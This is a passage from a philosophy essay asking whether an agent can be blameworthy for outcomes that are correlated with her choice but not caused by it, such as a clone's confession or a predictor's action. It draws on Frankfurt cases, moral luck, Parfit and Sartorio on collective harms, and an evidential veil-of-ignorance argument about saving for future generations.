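All three control their own acts in the ordinary way, at least if compatibilists are right. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that they are wrong. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither is up to us, our acts aren't either. On that view, the determinism that makes the twins match exactly also means neither is to blame even for her own confession. Adding some randomness might restore their freedom, but their acts would no longer be certain to match.

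Control over the distant outcome is harder to establish. Carlsmith would say that Twinky has it, and that the woman playing for the hospital does too if the predictor worked through her reasoning. The man who refuses Omega determines only what Omega would have done if the coin had landed heads. It landed tails, so there was no drowning for him to control.

Even if the clone would have stayed silent had Twinky chosen silence, that hardly guarantees that she controls the clone's answer, because a similar conditional doesn't guarantee control even over one's own acts. Earlier compatibilists used such a conditional to explain that control: you could have done otherwise if you would have done otherwise had you chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample. A person with an overwhelming compulsion might have held back if she had chosen to, but the compulsion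 left her unable to.

The knowledge condition is easier to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things an agent may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and her alternatives. Twinky knows that she is confessing, that she could stay silent, and that her clone will do whatever she does. Few real wrongdoers can predict another person's behaviour so well. The hospital's player knows how accurate the predictor is, and Omega explains her rules before asking for money. But the manager who wonders about Genghis Khan can't reasonably foresee anything, because nobody can say whether her reasoning had anything to do with his.

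But Twinky may agree with Lewis that her choice makes no difference to her clone's. If Carlsmith is right, she is then ignorant of something important about her act. Many philosophers think ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. A gym employee would be to blame if he threw away the instructions unread, mistook a button for a light switch and started a treadmill while a customer was standing on it. If Twinky sided with Lewis after studying decision theory for years, she wasn't careless in that way, so her ignorance may excuse her.

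Other philosophers hold that, to be blameworthy, people need only know the features that make an act wrong, not that it is wrong. Twinky knows that the answers match, but Lewis and Carlsmith disagree about whether the match makes confessing worse.

Another view is that blame depends on what the agent believes she is doing, even if she is mistaken. A prisoner who confessed despite being convinced by Carlsmith would then be more to blame than one who confessed after being convinced by Lewis. If Carlsmith is wrong, though, the first prisoner resembles someone who sticks pins in a doll to hurt a neighbour. We can blame her for her intentions, but not for any harm the neighbour suffers.

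### A bystander who does nothing

Twinky might say that she isn't to blame for the clone's confession because she couldn't have prevented it. This excuse relies on the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argues that this principle is false in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*.

In Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against the act, Black will step in and make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided the act, but he seems just as responsible for it as he would have been without Black.

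If Frankfurt is right, lacking the power to make a difference isn't by itself an excuse. A causal theorist who wants to excuse Twinky therefore needs another reason, and Frankfurt's explanation of his example suggests one. Black's presence doesn't matter because it played no part in leading Jones to act. Frankfurt later distinguished making an action unavoidable from bringing it about. Twinky's confession may make her clone's unavoidable, in the sense that once Twinky confesses, the clone can't stay silent. But the clone's own deliberation brings about the clone's confession.

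Suppose Black hides in the clone's room instead, ready to make it confess if it seems likely to stay silent. The clone never seems likely to, so he never steps in. It would now have confessed whatever Twinky chose, so its confession no longer depends on her. Yet both confessions come about as before, and by Frankfurt's reasoning a bystander who does nothing can't change who is responsible. So if Twinky isn't responsible for the clone's confession when Black is there, she isn't responsible for it when he is away either.

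Ordinary causes pass this test. A man who shoots someone is responsible for the death even if Black was waiting to fire in case he missed, because his bullet killed the victim. A believer in acausal influence could reply that the shared algorithm also still explains the clone's confession, since the clone confesses because the algorithm returns "confess". But that explanation, which is Soares's, doesn't make Twinky the source of what her clone does.

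Frankfurt's original example remains controversial. If the twitch shows that earlier causes guarantee Jones's decision, incompatibilists will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, he may still be able to do otherwise. This dilemma matters less for Carlsmith's twins, because Carlsmith already accepts that deterministic agents can choose freely. Some compatibilists also reject Frankfurt's argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that such stories shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. On that view, it matters again whether Twinky could have made the clone's answer different, and Lewis and Carlsmith will disagree about that.

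The hospital's player is more plausibly a source of the outcome. If the predictor examined how she reasons, her way of reasoning helped cause the box to be empty. She could be to blame if she knew, or should have known, that the predictor was coming, and did nothing about her attitude. But the box was already empty when she took both boxes, so that act wasn't the source of the hospital's loss.

### What people would have done

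The clone's confession may also count against Twinky by showing what she would have done in its place. Whether people can be to blame for what they would have done is part of the problem of *moral luck*, which arises when things outside people's control affect how we judge them morally.

Suppose one assassin kills his target, and another, just like him, misses because a passing bird deflects the bullet. A third would gladly have killed but never gets the chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman holds that all three may be equally blameworthy, although only the first is responsible for a death. Critics object that this view would make many people we consider blameless blameworthy, because they would do terrible things in the wrong circumstances, but Zimmerman accepts that consequence.

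Even if he is right, this doesn't make anyone responsible for additional events. The clone's confession may be good evidence of Twinky's character, but her own confession already provides that evidence, so the clone's reveals no further fault.

The case is harder when the coin in Omega's game lands heads. Omega then asks you for nothing, but she works out that you would have refused to pay on tails, so she lets a real stranger drown. The stranger dies because of what you would have done, even though you haven't done anything.

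It's still difficult to blame you. If you had never heard of the game, you couldn't have known that your attitude to $100 mattered to anyone. Refusing on tails isn't like murder either, because by then paying would have helped nobody. But Omega knew what she was doing when she let the stranger drown. It would be easier to blame you if you had known about the game before the toss and could have made yourself willing to pay, but decided not to. In that case, though, we would be blaming you for a decision you actually made, which put a stranger at risk to save $100.

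Some philosophers go further and deny that outcomes ever add to blame. Zimmerman thinks that even consequences the agent foresaw don't increase it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. If he is right, acausal influence can't make Twinky more blameworthy, because even the years her confession adds to the clone's sentence can't make her more blameworthy.

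### Harms that no single person could have prevented

Most people think outcomes matter, including some that nobody could have prevented alone. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), two men shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway. Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In his view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

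Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, described in a New Statesman article on acts with imperceptible effects, make the problem worse. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer turns up the pain dial for every victim by one step out of a thousand. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but by the end every victim is in agony.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he decided that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He distinguishes what you ought to do given your evidence from what you ought to do if you knew all the relevant facts, and says that blame should depend on the evidence you had. Given all the facts, Hitler's parents did the wrong thing when they had a child, but nobody should blame them because they couldn't have known. Each gunman, by contrast, had every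 reason to expect his bullet to kill, so we can blame each of them without mentioning the other.

Parfit also says that "Blame attaches only to individuals", and that a group can't deserve blame if every member is blameless. When you ask what you ought to do, he treats other people's actions as part of your circumstances. A causal theorist treats the clone's answer the same way.

Others have kept the idea of shared responsibility and looked for a better basis for it. Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, which involved far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city. Since each pilot could say that his bombs made no difference, Kutz bases the pilots' responsibility on the overlapping intentions that led them to take part. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* replies that people can be causally involved in a harm without making a difference to it.

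Olle Torpman defends a test of this sort in the collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman, eds., 2024). Under this test, you contribute to an outcome if your act belongs to a set of acts that is just sufficient for it, so that removing any of them would leave too few. Suppose you and four others do something harmful, and any four of you would have been enough to cause the harm. Your act belongs to four of the five possible sets of four, so you contributed even though the harm would have happened without you.

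Applied carelessly, this test would also count Twinky as a contributor to her clone's confession. Her confession and the fact that the clone is running the same program on the same inputs together guarantee that the clone confesses, and neither fact guarantees it alone. But the clone's confession would then contribute to hers in the same way, which seems too broad a notion of causal contribution. The test should consider only acts that could affect the outcome, and Twinky's confession can't affect what the clone says.

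### Two buttons

Sartorio (2004) poses a more serious challenge to the causal view in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*. A chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same time. They can't communicate, and each independently decides to keep reading a magazine. Sartorio argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, because pressing one button alone would have achieved nothing. Yet both seem responsible for it. Otherwise, each could escape responsibility by pointing out that the other had also behaved badly.

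Sartorio compares this with a case in which a machine was supposed to press the second button and jammed. The first worker is then to blame for not trying, but not for the explosion, which he couldn't have prevented. When two workers both fail to press their buttons, their joint failure causes the explosion. She holds that each is responsible for that joint failure, and therefore for the explosion.

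The people involved needn't even know about each other. In *A good cause* (Sartorio 2023), a lazy swimmer lets a child drown, unaware that someone else has just released sharks that would have stopped any rescue. If both had behaved decently, the child would have lived. So a causal theorist should probably give up the claim that people answer only for what they individually cause. She can still hold, as Sartorio proposes, that to answer for an outcome, people must be responsible for some cause of it.

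Suppose the two workers are exact copies. Carlsmith could then say that each had the power to prevent the explosion, because if one had pressed, the other would have too. But they seem no more to blame than two strangers who both kept reading. The workers are jointly responsible because they failed at a task they shared, whether or not they reasoned alike.

A machine could also take the second worker's place, pressing its button only if it predicts that you will press yours. It correctly predicts that you will be too lazy, so neither of you presses. You can't call this bad luck, as you could if the machine had jammed, because your laziness is the only reason it didn't press. If you knew how the machine worked, it seems fair to hold you responsible for the explosion. However, the connection is an ordinary causal one, since your laziness affected the machine.

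### Whether copies form a group

Instances of one algorithm can clearly form a group of Sartorio's kind when they produce an outcome together, as the copied workers do. Twinky and her clone also jointly produce the ten years they serve between them. But the clone acted alone in confessing, so Twinky can't become responsible for that confession by belonging to a group that caused it.

Olle Blomberg and Björn Petersson, in Campbell and Torpman's collection, argue that a group can be at fault even if every member has done what she individually should. In their example, parents in a small community can pay a tax for a public school or spend the money on private lessons. So few pay the tax that another parent who paid it would only make her own children worse off. The parents have therefore failed their children together, even though each of them may be blameless.

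Their account requires that each parent can ask, from the group's standpoint, what "we" should do, and that together the parents can do it. They don't have to be alike. A parent who identifies with the group can then appropriately feel guilty about what "we" did, even though she wasn't personally at fault. Parfit would object that nobody is left to blame if each parent is blameless.

Exact copies could be very good at this kind of reasoning, since they would all reach the same answer about what "we" should do. But an algorithm running in a predictor's notes or on a distant planet needn't share any task with you. Even when you do share one, the guilt that Blomberg and Petersson describe is about what the group did, and it doesn't make one copy's act another's.

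Sharing responsibility for an outcome also raises the question of how much blame each person should bear. Sartorio compares the two workers to members of a gang who share responsibility for a robbery. Each worker seems responsible for the whole explosion, not half of it. Some philosophers think adding people to a group reduces how much each one caused, and so how responsible each is. Sartorio denies that causal contributions come in degrees, which would rule out dividing the blame that way.

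How we divide the blame matters less when each copy commits a separate wrong. Suppose a thousand copies in a thousand towns each steal one purse. If we pooled the thefts and shared the blame equally, each copy would answer for one purse, just as it would without pooling. If each copy bore the whole blame, each would answer for a thousand. A thief who learned that she had 999 copies would then be responsible for 999 more thefts than an identical thief who had none, although both had stolen one purse for the same reasons. That would be an extreme form of moral luck, and it's hard to see what could justify it when a different copy stole each purse.

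### Choosing principles by their news value

Acausal reasoning may be more useful for working out what people owe one another than for deciding whom to blame. In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) apply it to a problem in the theory of justice. They start from the view, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, that just principles are those that rational, purely self-interested people would choose together behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are.

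The view has trouble explaining why anyone should save for later generations. Suppose the parties (the people choosing) know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Rawls saw that they would have no selfish reason to save, because earlier generations have either saved or not, and the parties can't change that. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem likewise reasons that the million is already in the box or not, and that their choice can't change this.

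The problem is worse for the first generation. Suppose its members can either consume everything and have no children, or save and have children who will live much better than they do. If the parties believe that their choice will cause one of these outcomes, they can infer that they belong to the first generation, because nobody can choose whether she herself ever exists. Being selfish, they choose to save nothing and have no children.

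Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the parties should treat their agreement as evidence of which principles their society follows, not as a cause of it. The parties also assume that everyone, past and future, complies with the chosen principles. If they agree on a principle that requires saving, they learn that earlier generations saved for them. They can't conclude that they are the first generation, since they may be the better-off children. Following evidential decision theory (EDT), they choose to save because agreeing to save is better news.

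This avoids some of the usual objections to acting on news. The parties' choice is conveniently stipulated to have no effects, so a causal theorist in their position would have no preference among the principles, and nobody gives up a certain $1,000 just to get good news. The parties also don't have to estimate how similarly different generations reason, because the assumption of full compliance supplies the correlation.

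Which principle the parties should choose is less obvious. In one example, the first generation has a well-being of 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it has a well-being of 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and have 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three ways of valuing the decision to save:

- Averaging what each generation can expect if it exists gives (1 + 13)/2 = 7, so saving is better.
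- Treating the three possible positions as equally likely gives (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5, so saving and not saving are equally good.
- Averaging within each outcome and then weighting by the chances gives ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, so saving is worse.

Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the last method, which ranks options by their expected average well-being. When people make several choices in a row, the other methods can lead to plans that are worse for everyone. In one case, averaging each generation's expectations leads to a plan that gives the first generation a well-being of 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given it 3 or 11, and no second generation exists under either plan. They acknowledge the well-known moral objections to maximising average well-being. They argue that the selfish parties behind the veil wouldn't be swayed by these objections, but that the objections might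 still count against the whole contractualist approach.

The argument doesn't make the parties answerable for the past. If they agreed to save nothing, they would learn that their predecessors had saved nothing, but they wouldn't have caused this, and any blame would belong to the predecessors. Real people who live under a principle of saving are responsible in the ordinary way for what they leave to their successors.
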